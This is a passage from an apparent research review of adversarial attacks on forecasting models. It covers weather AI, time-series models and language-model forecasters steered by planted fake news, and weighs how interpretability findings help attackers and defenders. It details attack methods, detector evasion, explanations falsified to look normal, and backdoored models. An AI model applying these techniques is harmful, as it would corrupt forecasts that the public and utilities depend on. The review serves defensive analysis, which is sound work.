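In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used the model's weights in their attack on FourCastNet, a weather model from NVIDIA. They tried to make its forecast for the next day resemble the weather expected five days ahead. This worked even when they altered only the temperature near the ground, one of the model's 20 variables. When they altered temperatures only over South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information between regions. They tested mainly temperature, so the study provides little evidence about storms.

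Arif and colleagues stress that their changes were smaller than random noise that FourCastNet is known to tolerate. The changes were 0.565 times the size of the noise in the global temperature attack and 0.105 times in the South American one. These ratios compare total sizes, and the noise covers all 20 variables everywhere, while the attacks altered only some values. Per altered value, the changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the global attack (0.565 × √20) and about twice as large in the South American one. The attacks were therefore far more efficient than random noise at changing the forecast, but they were probably easier to spot than the published ratios suggest.

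Changing a storm's forecast track over many days is harder. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), Deng, Santos and colleagues altered GraphCast's inputs so that a separate program, which finds storms in a forecast by fixed rules, would output a false track. They had GraphCast's weights and allowed changes of up to three standard deviations, a far looser limit than in the GenCast study. Across ten major cyclones, they produced about 65% of the tracks they wanted.

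The attacks could shift GraphCast's forecast track for Hurricane Zeta in 2020 by an average of 180 or 240 km, but not by 480 or 755 km. At 755 km, the real track disappeared from the forecast but the false one did not appear, which suggests that erasing a storm is easier than sending it somewhere specific. GraphCast builds its forecast from the weather at two moments, so an attacker who alters only those has limited control over the forecast for a week later.

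### What weights are worth on a time series

The weather studies all gave the attacker the forecasting model's weights, so they can't show how much the weights contributed. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with and without the weights on six time-series foundation models. When they had the weights, they used gradients to find damaging changes to the inputs. Otherwise, they tried changes, looked at the resulting forecasts and kept whatever worked.

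They measured damage by the relative rise in error:

(error after the attack − error before) / error before

A score of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 1 means it doubled the error. The table shows the results for the Jena Weather dataset and for electricity consumption.

| Model | Jena Weather, with weights | Jena Weather, without | Electricity, with weights | Electricity, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
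| TimesFM | 38.32 | 2.19 | 27.25 | 1.45 |
| Moirai | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| UniTS | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 1.25 | not tested | 0.53 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.19 | not tested | 0.05 |

Access to TimesFM's weights made the attack on Jena Weather about 17 times as damaging. The attack raised the error from roughly 5% of the average reading to nearly 200% with the weights, and to about 16% without them. Zhang and colleagues warn that their measure can exaggerate the damage to a model that was already very accurate. That can't be the main explanation here, because UniTS was equally accurate on these data and its error rose by only 0.40. Zhang's team tested an older version of TimesFM than the one NextEra is deploying, and the newer one may behave differently.

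The results for TimeMoE seem to show the opposite, since the attack without weights did more damage on all eight datasets. The model contains many small networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each input to a few of them. A slight change to the input can make the gate choose different experts. The gradient describes only what happens while the choice stays the same, so it can give the attacker a useless direction. An attacker without the weights avoids this problem by trying changes and watching the forecast. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it separately.

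Having the weights cannot leave an attacker worse off, because someone with a copy of TimeMoE can also run the trial-and-error method on it and choose whichever attack works better. The score of 0.04 shows that one method failed, but TimeMoE may still be vulnerable to attackers who have its weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested Chronos only with attacks that don't use its weights, because Chronos rounds each input value into one of a fixed set of bins. A tiny change usually leaves a value in the same bin and has no effect, while a slightly larger one moves it to the next bin, so ordinary gradients are useless. Chronos-2 instead turns stretches of a series directly into lists of numbers, so it may not have the same protection.

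These attacks were much less subtle than the one on GenCast. The scores are averages over several limits on the size of the change, and the loosest limit allowed every value in the series to change by as much as the variance of the series. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, every point could move by a full standard deviation, which an engineer looking at a plot would probably notice.

The benefit of having the weights also depends on what the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues tried to push forecasts towards chosen targets and measured how much of the distance they covered. When they tried to halve TimesFM's whole forecast, they covered about 70% of the distance with the weights and 61% without. When they tried to shift only the last quarter of the forecast, they covered 29% with the weights, but without them the forecast ended up 10% further from the target. Someone who wants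 to raise only the evening peak in a grid operator's forecast would therefore benefit more from the weights than someone who wants to lower the whole forecast.

### A thousand queries in 500 days

An attacker without the weights can estimate a gradient by slightly changing each input in turn and measuring how the forecast responds. In the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the series had only 128 values, so a few hundred queries were enough to change every one. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks* (2025) describes the same approach for models that forecast electricity demand. The approach works only if the attacker can query the model, and a utility has little reason to let outsiders query the one in its control room.

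For weather models, the waiting time is prohibitive. Imgrund and colleagues take 1,000 queries as a low estimate for an attack without weights. If a weather centre runs its model every 12 hours and each run counts as one query, the attacker needs

1,000 × 12 hours = 12,000 hours = 500 days.

Testing each of GenCast's 5 million input values separately would take an attacker about 6,800 years. The weather also changes between runs, so the attacker would never test two changes on the same input. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the attacker would have to find a single change that works in all weather, which nobody has yet shown to be possible for GenCast.

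This calculation applies to a centre that runs its model on a schedule and accepts no outside data. An online service that lets customers submit their own data might answer 1,000 queries in an afternoon, but fast answers do not guarantee success. In the cyclone study, Deng and colleagues also tried to fool the storm-tracking program with a method that used only queries. They could run the program as often as they liked, but after an hour and a half the method had produced none of the tracks they wanted.

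### Attacking a copy

An attacker who can't get a model's weights may be able to calculate the input changes on a similar model, called a surrogate, in the hope that they also work on the target. Deng and colleagues used this approach for the storm-tracking program, whose fixed rules have no gradients. They trained a neural network to imitate the program and calculated gradients through the imitation.

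One forecasting model can also serve as a surrogate for attacking another. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports attacks that used one of four models as the surrogate and the other three as targets. The best attack method did nearly twice as much damage to the targets as the next best. According to *GENADA* (2026), a study of models that classify time series, a surrogate should have the same training data as the target and ideally a similar design. The surrogate's own resistance to attack seems to matter less. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relationship between a surrogate's resistance and its effectiveness among 68 image classifiers hardened against attack, though forecasting models may differ.

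If a weather centre keeps its model private, an attacker could train an imitation on the centre's published forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow, because the attacker can't choose the inputs and has to wait for each new forecast.

A utility that downloads Chronos-2 and trains it further on its own records is more vulnerable. The utility's weights are private, but the public model has the same design and shares most of the training, so it is close to the ideal surrogate that *GENADA* describes. An attack calculated on the public version would probably work at least partly on the utility's version. None of these studies tested this case, although it may be the most common one in practice.

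### Planting news for a language-model forecaster

Language-model forecasters take in news articles, so an attacker can alter their input by publishing one. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built three forecasters similar to the Berkeley system on small open models. They added invented articles to an archive of 17.4 million real ones and asked 500 questions whose answers were already known. In one of the forecasters, a single invented article per question flipped 56% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the attacker, moving them across the 50% line. Ten articles flipped 89%, while simply rerunning the same forecaster flipped about 12%.

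The articles worked equally well whether Lu and Zhang labelled them as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. Articles written by one language model also worked against a forecaster built on a different one, so the attacker did not need to know which model the forecaster used.

Larger models still have this problem. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models from leading developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Showing the models an invented article reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that opposed it and 74% of the opposing forecasts on prediction-market questions. Some share-price forecasts were so close to zero that 17% reversed when rerun without the article. A genuine article in the same position changed the share-price decision 22% of the time, compared with 64% for the invented one, so the models were responding mainly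 to the false claim and not just to new text.

A real forecasting system would first have to find the invented article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, one of them from xAI, from their published descriptions. These systems run many searches for each question, and they found the article in about 90% of runs on share prices, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. They also read many other articles and average several forecasts, which reduced the article's effect. One of the two systems still reversed 33% of opposing forecasts on share prices and 63% on politics.

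The archives in this experiment held only a few thousand passages, so an invented article would face much more competition on the open web. That competition may not offer much protection, since Lu and Zhang's forecasters still retrieved 84% of the invented articles from a far larger archive. In both studies, though, the researchers put the articles directly into the archive, whereas a real attacker would have to get a search service to index them.

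Zhang and Stadie found that average accuracy barely changed under attack, because the attacker's preferred answer was sometimes right. A platform that judged forecasters only by accuracy could therefore miss the attack.

### Defences

A weather centre can check an AI forecast against a physics-based one. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this fails if the centre checks only when the AI model predicts an extreme event, because an attacker may be trying to hide one. A centre that always runs both kinds of model, as the European centre does, would at least see any disagreement. It would still have to decide which forecast to believe, because AI models sometimes predict extreme weather earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

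Developers can also train a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. This has worked in other fields, but Imgrund and colleagues expect it to be very expensive for large weather models and perhaps to make them less accurate. They suggest using only trusted data sources where safety is critical. That would also reduce accuracy, and an attacker might still compromise a trusted source.

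The cyclone study gives some reason to think altered inputs can be detected. Deng and colleagues built a detector that learned the usual patterns in weather data. At a threshold that 95% of normal data would pass, it caught 30% of their altered inputs. After they adjusted it using examples of the attack, it caught 80%, with no false alarms in the test. At the strictest threshold, neither version caught anything. The test covered ten storms and one type of attack, and the changes to the inputs were much larger than those in the GenCast study. The results do show that a published attack can help defenders, who need examples to train detectors on.

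Zhang and colleagues found that time-series forecasts were most sensitive to the last few values before the forecast begins, so those readings deserve the closest checks. They also found that giving a model 512 past values instead of 128 made it more accurate on clean data but raised its error under attack more than sevenfold. A utility worried about tampering might accept a slightly less accurate forecast based on a shorter history.

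Defences against planted news have so far been easy to get around or have rejected much of the genuine news. Lu and Zhang blocked articles from unfamiliar publishers, which worked until they labelled the planted articles with the names of familiar publishers. In Zhang and Stadie, language models asked to spot fabrications flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. Another defence divides the news among several runs and takes the median forecast, so that one false article can affect only one run. Combining this with a filter stopped attacks that used four articles but not those that used sixteen, and it discarded 39% of the genuine news. It also requires control over the archive, which a system that searches the open web does not have.

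### What the weights give an attacker

Weights currently seem close to essential for attacking weather models. Every successful weather-model attack described here used them, and the alternatives are a slow imitation of the model or an impractical number of queries. An attacker who can query a time-series model may do considerable damage without its weights, but having them can make the damage much greater and the control more precise. Attackers don't need weights to manipulate language-model forecasters.

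An attacker with a copy of GraphCast's weights can also test thousands of changes in private and use only the one that works. The attacker still needs access to the input data, though, and getting it may be the harder part when the data come from a satellite or a utility's meters. Sometimes access to the data is enough. Deng and colleagues mention that French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather. If the bets depended on the recorded temperature, anyone tampering with the sensors would not have needed to fool a forecasting model.

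None of these attacks used an interpretability finding. Calculating a gradient involves working backwards from the forecast through every layer to the inputs, so the result reflects whatever features and circuits the model contains, even if nobody has identified them.

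## What an interpretability finding adds for an attacker

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge open weights by their marginal risk, which is the same idea as marginal uplift. The uplift from a published finding depends on who is reading it.

A published feature mostly saves time for an attacker who has the model's weights and could have found it alone, but an attacker without the weights might learn something new from it. No published experiment seems to have given attackers a circuit-level finding about a forecasting model and measured whether it improved their attacks, so the evidence comes from related problems.

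### Narrowing the search for harmful inputs

People have used findings about internal features to fool image classifiers by hand. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, researchers mapped the features of one classifier and looked for any that served two unrelated purposes. One feature seemed to respond to both a shark's open mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled it a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the classifier switched to the intended label on about two in five. They add that patches found by ordinary optimisation are far more effective, so an attacker with the weights would have little use for the map.

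An interpretability finding might help an attacker more if they don't have the model's weights. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), researchers worked out what individual neurons in an image classifier respond to. One neuron that counted towards the label "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. Making the water blue changed the label to "grotto", both in that network and in several others they had not studied. Another trick, placing an igloo in a corridor to produce the label "clean room", did not work across the other networks. The researchers suspect that the shared mistakes come from biases in the training data. Many AI weather models learn from the same records of past weather, so they may share weaknesses too, but that is a guess.

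Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer a reason why such attacks transfer between models. They built small artificial classifiers that had to represent many features with only a few numbers, so changing one feature also changed others. They could predict the best attack from how the features were arranged, and it closely matched the attack found using gradients (a similarity of 0.92 or more, where 1 is identical). As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

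The close match means an attacker with the weights learns nothing new from the theory. An attacker without them could in principle work from a published description, but would need the directions of many features, not just the name of one. It is also unclear whether forecasting models pack their features this tightly, since Yıldırım found little evidence of this in a small model.

The largest reported gain comes from computer security. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes an attack on programs that detect malicious software. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the detector later ignores files containing it. The researchers chose the pattern using SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. According to *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*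 (2023), the attack succeeded up to three times as often as a simple search without explanations. *XSub* (2024) describes an attack that uses explanations to keep the number of queries to a classifier constant, which would help an attacker who can't query the target freely.

Two attacks of this kind concerned forecasting. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* summarises one that ranks past readings by importance and alters only the most important, to make the changes harder to notice. But altering fewer readings may make an attack easier to detect. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) tested a detector for energy forecasts against an attack that altered only 40% of the readings. The attack had to change each of those readings more, and the detector caught it slightly more often than an attack that altered all the readings.

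*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) measures the uplift for the other attack, which targeted a model that forecasts traffic speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The attack altered 10% of the sensors, and the paper compares several ways of choosing which. The explanation-based method, saliency, uses gradients to rank sensors by how strongly they affect the forecast error.

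| How the attacker chose the sensors | Average error, with the weights | Average error, using a surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.03 | 1.98 |
| At random | 6.15 | 4.24 |
| Most central in the road network | 6.17 | 4.49 |
| By saliency | 6.47 | 4.56 |

When attackers had the model's weights, choosing targets by saliency did about 8% more damage than choosing at random. With a surrogate model it did about 14% more, but an attacker with a road map could have achieved most of that gain without any explanation of the model. On data from Los Angeles, ten versions of the attack all raised the error from 6.35 to between 7.70 and 7.94, and saliency had no consistent advantage. The attackers also recalculated saliency as traffic changed, so a fixed ranking in a published paper would probably have helped them less.

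Influential inputs can be poor targets. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, studied a neural network that sets the output of power stations from the demand at each point on a grid. This is a control problem, not a forecast, but like a forecasting model, the network takes many related measurements as input. For each input, they found the largest change that would escape a detector and measured how far it moved the network's output. They ranked the inputs by this damage and compared the ranking with one based on SHAP importance.

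On the largest grid, with 198 inputs, the top tenth of the two rankings overlapped by 20 to 25%, depending on the detector, compared with about 10% for two random lists. The top fifth overlapped by 20 to 27.5%, compared with about 20% by chance. Importance was a weak guide to where an attacker could do undetected damage, because detectors flag an influential measurement when it stops matching its neighbours.

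Chowdhury and colleagues then divided each input's importance by a measure of how strongly it shapes the normal pattern in the data. The new ranking overlapped with the true one by 70 to 77.5%. Producing it required normal operating data and a copy of the network, but no knowledge of the detector. A utility that published such a ranking for its own model would reveal much more than one that published a chart of important inputs.

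To help an attacker, a finding must also improve on easy attacks that need no insight into the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) concludes that attacks on one type of forecasting model "can be easily constructed without knowledge of the forecaster". In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), the attacker has only historical data, trains a substitute demand model on it and uses gradients to alter temperature readings. In a test on Swiss demand, the altered readings also misled the real model.

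A full circuit might help an attacker more than these methods where queries are scarce and the input is enormous, as at a weather centre, but only if the circuit is reliable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in equivalent examples can be enough to produce a substantially different circuit for the same behaviour.

### Biasing a forecast from inside

MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened a cyclone feature by changing GraphCast's activity in the middle of its calculation. That activity exists only in the memory of the computer running the model. Someone who tampers with satellite data can influence it, but only through the earlier layers, which mix the altered data with everything else. They can't turn one feature up by 10% and leave the rest alone. They could use gradients to search for data that came close to that effect, but it would be simpler to search directly for data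 that changed the forecast.

An insider, an intruder or someone offering an altered copy of the model for download could therefore make the edit. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers who release weights can no longer see what people do with them. People have used findings about language models' internals to weaken the safety training of open-weight models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability. GraphCast has no safety training to remove, but a malicious copy could underestimate storms without users noticing.

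For an insider at a weather centre, the cyclone feature is probably the most useful finding anyone has published about a forecasting model, because it offers a way to alter a forecast and keep it realistic. If an intruder cut every forecast wind speed by 10% after the model had finished, the winds would no longer fit the pressure around the storm's eye, and a routine physical check could reveal the change. Moderate changes to the cyclone feature avoid this problem, and MacMillan and Ouellette released their code.

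Even so, the insider could instead retrain the model on doctored records in which storms are weaker, which would take more work but no interpretability. However realistic the altered forecasts looked, a centre that ran an official copy of the model on the same data would see the difference at once. A user who compared a downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the developer's would also know that someone had changed the weights.

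Published features have already made language-model forecasters easier to steer. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) used a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models to try to change how a language model reasons about time when it makes predictions. The researchers did not have to train an autoencoder, and public labels helped them check which features were relevant. They wanted to improve forecasts, but someone could use the same materials to bias them. A person who controls such a system could also just instruct it to be more pessimistic, but editing a feature has the advantage that nobody would find the change by reading the instructions.

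### Gaming a model that scores people

People can change their behaviour after reading about a model that makes predictions about them, unlike the weather that GraphCast predicts. Suppose a utility forecasts each new customer's chance of missing a payment and requires a $200 deposit if the forecast is above 20%. For a group of 100 customers, the forecast is an accurate 26%, so 26 of them will miss a payment.

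An interpretability study then shows that the forecast drops by eight percentage points for anyone who chooses paperless billing, because careful payers tend to choose it. Avoiding the deposit is worth $60 to each customer, and switching takes $5 of effort. All 100 switch, and their forecasts fall to 18%, so nobody pays a deposit. Twenty-six still miss a payment, and the utility has no deposits to cover the loss.

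Moritz Hardt and colleagues analysed this problem in 2016 under the name strategic classification. In their model, an institution announces a rule, people change their data whenever doing so leaves them better off overall, and the institution tries to choose a rule that will still work after those changes. The utility could lower its limit to 12%, which would catch the customers who switched, but it would also catch a customer whose unmanipulated data produced a forecast of 15%.

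Gaming the forecast can also reduce missed payments. Suppose the forecast drops by the same eight points for customers who keep a month's bill in savings, and that these savings do prevent missed payments. Building them up costs a customer $40 in effort, which is still less than $60. If only this finding becomes public, 18 customers miss a payment instead of 26, and both sides gain. If both findings become public, customers will take the $5 option. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have studied how to design scores that reward useful effort.

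The utility can't determine which kind it is dealing with from interpretability alone. Interpretability can show that the model's predictions depend on paperless billing, but not whether paperless billing makes anyone pay on time.

A factory could exploit demand forecasts in a similar way. A utility may pay it to use less electricity at busy times than its forecast normal use. If the factory's manager knows that the forecast depends mostly on the latest readings, the factory can run its machines hard just beforehand to raise the forecast and collect a larger payment for stopping. Zhang's team found that time-series models are most sensitive to the last few values. A manager could use that finding directly, but would first have to translate "feature 4616 in block 11" into meter readings. The example is hypothetical, and an observant manager could work out the same trick from a few months of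 bills.

### What explanations leak

Some companies keep their model private but explain its forecasts to customers. Those explanations can give the model away. Take a simple model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Someone who sees only forecasts needs n + 1 well-chosen queries to work out all n weights and the constant b, or 129 queries for a model with 128 inputs. If each forecast comes with its gradients, one query is enough, because the gradients are the weights, and subtracting the weighted inputs from the forecast gives b.

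Neural networks are harder to copy, but Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradients still help an attacker. They proved that someone who receives gradients can reconstruct a two-layer network with a number of queries that does not grow with the number of inputs. In their experiments, reconstructing a network from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstructing it from predictions.

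Explanations can also reveal training data. In a membership-inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Reza Shokri and colleagues reported in 2021 that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of this information, because they show how close an input is to the boundary between two predictions. Most forecasting models have no such boundary, so the result may not apply to them directly.

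*Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) applies the same concern to energy forecasts for smart homes. The attacker sees SHAP explanations for some forecasts but not the model's weights or training data. The attacker tries to learn whether a given household was in the training data, or to infer general patterns such as when people tend to be at home. The researchers define a set of attacks based on SHAP and propose a training method to reduce the leakage.

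This risk comes mainly from services that explain one forecast after another. A paper about features in Chronos can't leak a secret model, because Amazon has already published the weights. A utility that studied a private model trained on its customers' meter data would need to be more careful. Researchers often illustrate a feature with the inputs that activate it most strongly, and here those could be real households' records.

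### Explanations that look normal during an attack

Manipulated data can go undetected even when a defender checks the model's reasons as well as its answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed how in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (February 2026). They attacked both models that sort time series into classes, such as normal and abnormal heartbeats, and methods that highlight the part of the series behind each decision.

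The attack changes the series to make the model predict a chosen wrong class while the explanation highlights the part of the series that a correct explanation should. It does this by minimising the sum of two penalties, one for missing the chosen class and one for departing from that explanation. It finds a short stretch that matters for both goals and strengthens or weakens some of the frequencies in it, which keeps the result smooth. No reading could change by more than 10% of the series' range.

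The table gives results for one explanation method, TimeX++. "Success" is the share of series the attack moved to the chosen class. "Agreement" measures how well the explanation matched the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Change to the data | Success, artificial series | Agreement, artificial series | Success, heartbeats | Agreement, heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.014 | 0.786 | 0.093 | 0.636 |
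| Ordinary attack | 0.846 | 0.258 | 0.946 | 0.639 |
| Attack on both prediction and explanation | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.951 | 0.713 |

On the artificial series, an ordinary attack badly distorted the explanation, so a defender could have noticed it. The new attack was just as successful, but its explanation looked more normal than the one for harmless random changes. On the heartbeat data, however, even the ordinary attack, which was not designed to preserve the explanation, left it about as close to the reference as random changes did. The same was true on two of the other datasets, so explanations often give no warning even when the attacker doesn't try to manipulate them.

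Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of both the classifier and the explanation method, and they did not test forecasting models. The explanation method highlights the inputs behind a decision, so the results don't directly cover a monitor that watches internal features, but the same logic probably applies. If a weather centre announced that it raises an alarm whenever the cyclone feature behaves oddly, an attacker with the weights could design the attack to keep that feature normal as well. This extra goal might make the attack harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

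An attacker can also change the explanation and leave the prediction alone. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) changed the explanations for image classifiers while keeping the predicted class, using only the models' predictions and explanations. They suggest the method would work on time series but did not try it. An engineer who received a correct demand forecast with a false explanation might look for a fault in the wrong place.

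An attacker who supplies the model has even more freedom. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes classifiers altered to produce both the attacker's chosen prediction and chosen explanation when a hidden trigger appears in the input. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a downloaded copy is unaltered.

### The same findings in a defender's hands

Marginal uplift also applies to defenders. In the traffic study, Liu and colleagues trained the model on examples from their own attack. Its error under several other attacks fell from about 6.15 to 2.46, while its error on clean data rose only from 2.03 to 2.09. But ordinary training on altered data, which does not use saliency, lowered the error under attack to about 2.55, so knowing which sensors mattered most helped defenders about as little as it had helped attackers.

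A model's internal activity can also be used to detect unusual data. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a system that stores this activity as a reference, without requiring anyone to name a feature. The energy-forecast detector in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* doesn't need named features either. It forecasts from several thinned-out versions of the same series and checks whether the results agree. Against the attack on 40% of readings, it missed 1% of the altered series and wrongly rejected 5.8% of the clean ones. A detector based on named features would have to improve on those rates to justify the extra work.

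Circuits may help more with repairs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes training language models against attacks more efficient by using the idea that a few components drive many behaviours. A forecasting team that knew which components made its model overreact to a sudden jump could do the same. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that forecasters could also use the cyclone feature to produce unlikely but realistic storms for planning, without running a large set of forecasts.

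In a post on the forum LessWrong, Marius argues that interpretability generally gives defenders an advantage. The post is mainly about capability gains, not attacks on inputs, but it draws a useful distinction. Marius thinks that general methods have a clear defensive advantage, while understanding one specific phenomenon very well might have almost none. For example, every utility can use a method for finding features to inspect its own model, while a detailed account of one model's blind spot helps only the people who run that model or want to attack it.

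There is little reason to worry about publishing a description of a blind spot in an open model, because attackers with the weights have better tools and defenders often don't know that the blind spot exists. There is more reason to worry when a utility has built a private model on a public one. The utility would be the right party to check whether the blind spot remains after its own training, since it has both sets of weights and can run the test in an afternoon.

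## Interpretability results that make models more capable

Capability gain is a worry about people who use a published explanation of how a model works to build a better one. Unlike attackers, who want a forecast to be wrong or at least to profit when it is, these people want a model to work better. Using the explanation this way breaks no rules and is often the reason they read the paper.

Coordinated disclosure does little to reduce the risk from findings that make models more capable, because there is no flaw to repair and the developer is the one most likely to use the finding. Any harm comes later, from the improved models, and is hard to trace to one paper.

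### Why understanding might speed up progress

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, McKernon and Shovelain (2023) argue that interpretability research can make AI more dangerous, because people can improve a model more easily when they understand it, and more powerful AI is more dangerous. They accept that the research can also make AI safer, so the dispute is about which effect is larger.

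The main example given for the general claim that insight leads to better models is Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. Its developers found that earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they learned from, and they beat those models with a smaller one trained on more text. The example supports the general claim but provides little evidence about interpretability, because the developers compared the scores of many trained models and did not need to look inside any of them.

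A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect the harm to be larger. Anyone can use an interpretability advance to make models either safer or more capable, but more people work on capability and their problem is easier, so they will use it more. Another commenter replies that if capability is easy because there are many ways to improve a model, one more way may add little, while a first workable approach to a hard safety problem could be worth a great deal. Neither commenter had data to settle the point.

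Another participant in these debates proposed testing whether a new method raises a safety score and, separately, whether it raises general accuracy. These tests would detect a method that directly improves a model, but not an idea that inspires someone else's design a year later, as happened with induction heads.

### From induction heads to H3

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, components of a language model that continue a pattern by finding where it occurred before. If a text has mentioned "Santee Cooper" and the word "Santee" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier mention and makes the model more likely to predict "Cooper" next.

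Induction heads occur in transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every word with every other word, so its computation grows as N², where N is the length of the text. A state-space model carries a running summary through the text, and in the version discussed here its computation grows as N log N. Going from 1,000 words to 100,000 multiplies the computation by 10,000 for attention and by about 167 for the state-space model. In 2022, however, state-space models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

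In December 2022, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tried to close the gap between state-space models and attention with H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos). They used small artificial tasks to find out what state-space models lacked. One task was to continue a repeated pattern, as an induction head does. Another was associative recall, in which the model reads pairs such as "a 2, b 7, c 4" and must answer 7 when it sees "b" again. Earlier state-space models struggled to remember and compare items in this way. The researchers gave H3 a mechanism for doing so, and it nearly matched attention on the tasks.

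The H3 and Hyena papers both acknowledge interpretability research. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the H3 paper sketches how a two-layer attention model could solve associative recall and credits Anthropic's paper for the idea. The paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, acknowledges "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". McKernon and Shovelain quote a report that the work on induction heads was a core motivation for two capability papers, apparently these two, and that their authors confirmed this.

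Still, the core of H3, like its name, came from HiPPO, an earlier mathematical method for compressing a long sequence into a fixed amount of memory. Researchers were also using associative recall as a test before anyone had described an induction head. Anthropic's paper seems to have helped the team see what was missing, but they might have found it anyway.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted that designs of this kind were unlikely to become the state of the art. A commenter on the post went further, saying they knew of no improvement credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew. These designs have since done better than that comment suggested, though they have supplemented transformers rather than replaced them. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a state-space model whose basic unit combines the one in H3 with another standard component,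 and tested it on an induction-head task. NVIDIA and AI21 Labs have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention, and a descendant of Hyena became the basis of Evo, a model that reads and writes DNA.

This is a real case of interpretability research contributing to more capable models, and it is bigger than it looked at first. It also shows how hard such contributions are to measure. Anthropic's paper was one influence on one ancestor of Mamba, and nobody can say how much later Mamba would have arrived without it.

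### Removing layers from Chronos and MOMENT

For forecasting models, the clearest case comes from Wiliński and colleagues, the team that steered Chronos into predicting waves from flat data. In the same paper they asked whether some layers repeat the work of others. They ran many series through a model, recorded the activity of two layers in tables X and Y, centred each column on zero, and calculated a similarity score called centred kernel alignment:

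CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two layers arrange the series in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

In the larger models, long blocks of neighbouring layers had very similar activity. The researchers picked out these blocks by eye, kept the first and last layer of each, and removed the layers in between.

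| Model | Layers removed | Estimated size (MB) | Time per series (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Large | 14 of 24 | 1,302 to 616 | 20.88 to 19.82 |
| Chronos-Large | 13 of 24 in the encoder | 2,704 to 2,080 | 59.95 to 56.82 |

Wiliński and colleagues write that pruning made inference up to 52% faster, but their timings do not support this. Both models ran about 5% faster with all the blocks pruned, and the best result for any version was 7%. The 52% figure probably comes from the size of MOMENT, which fell by 52.7%. An appendix describes setting the weights of the unwanted layers to zero, which may explain the small gain, since a computer takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Code that skipped the layers should run faster.

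Without further training, the smaller Chronos was also worse at forecasting electricity demand. Its error, measured relative to a simple forecast that repeats the past, rose from 1.43 to 2.59 on Australian demand and from 0.63 to 1.28 on Texas demand. Pruning only the three middle layers of the second block lowered the error on 18 of 27 datasets, usually slightly, much as removing 64 features together improved the forecasts in Mishra's study. The fully pruned MOMENT was about as accurate as the original if the researchers trained it further.

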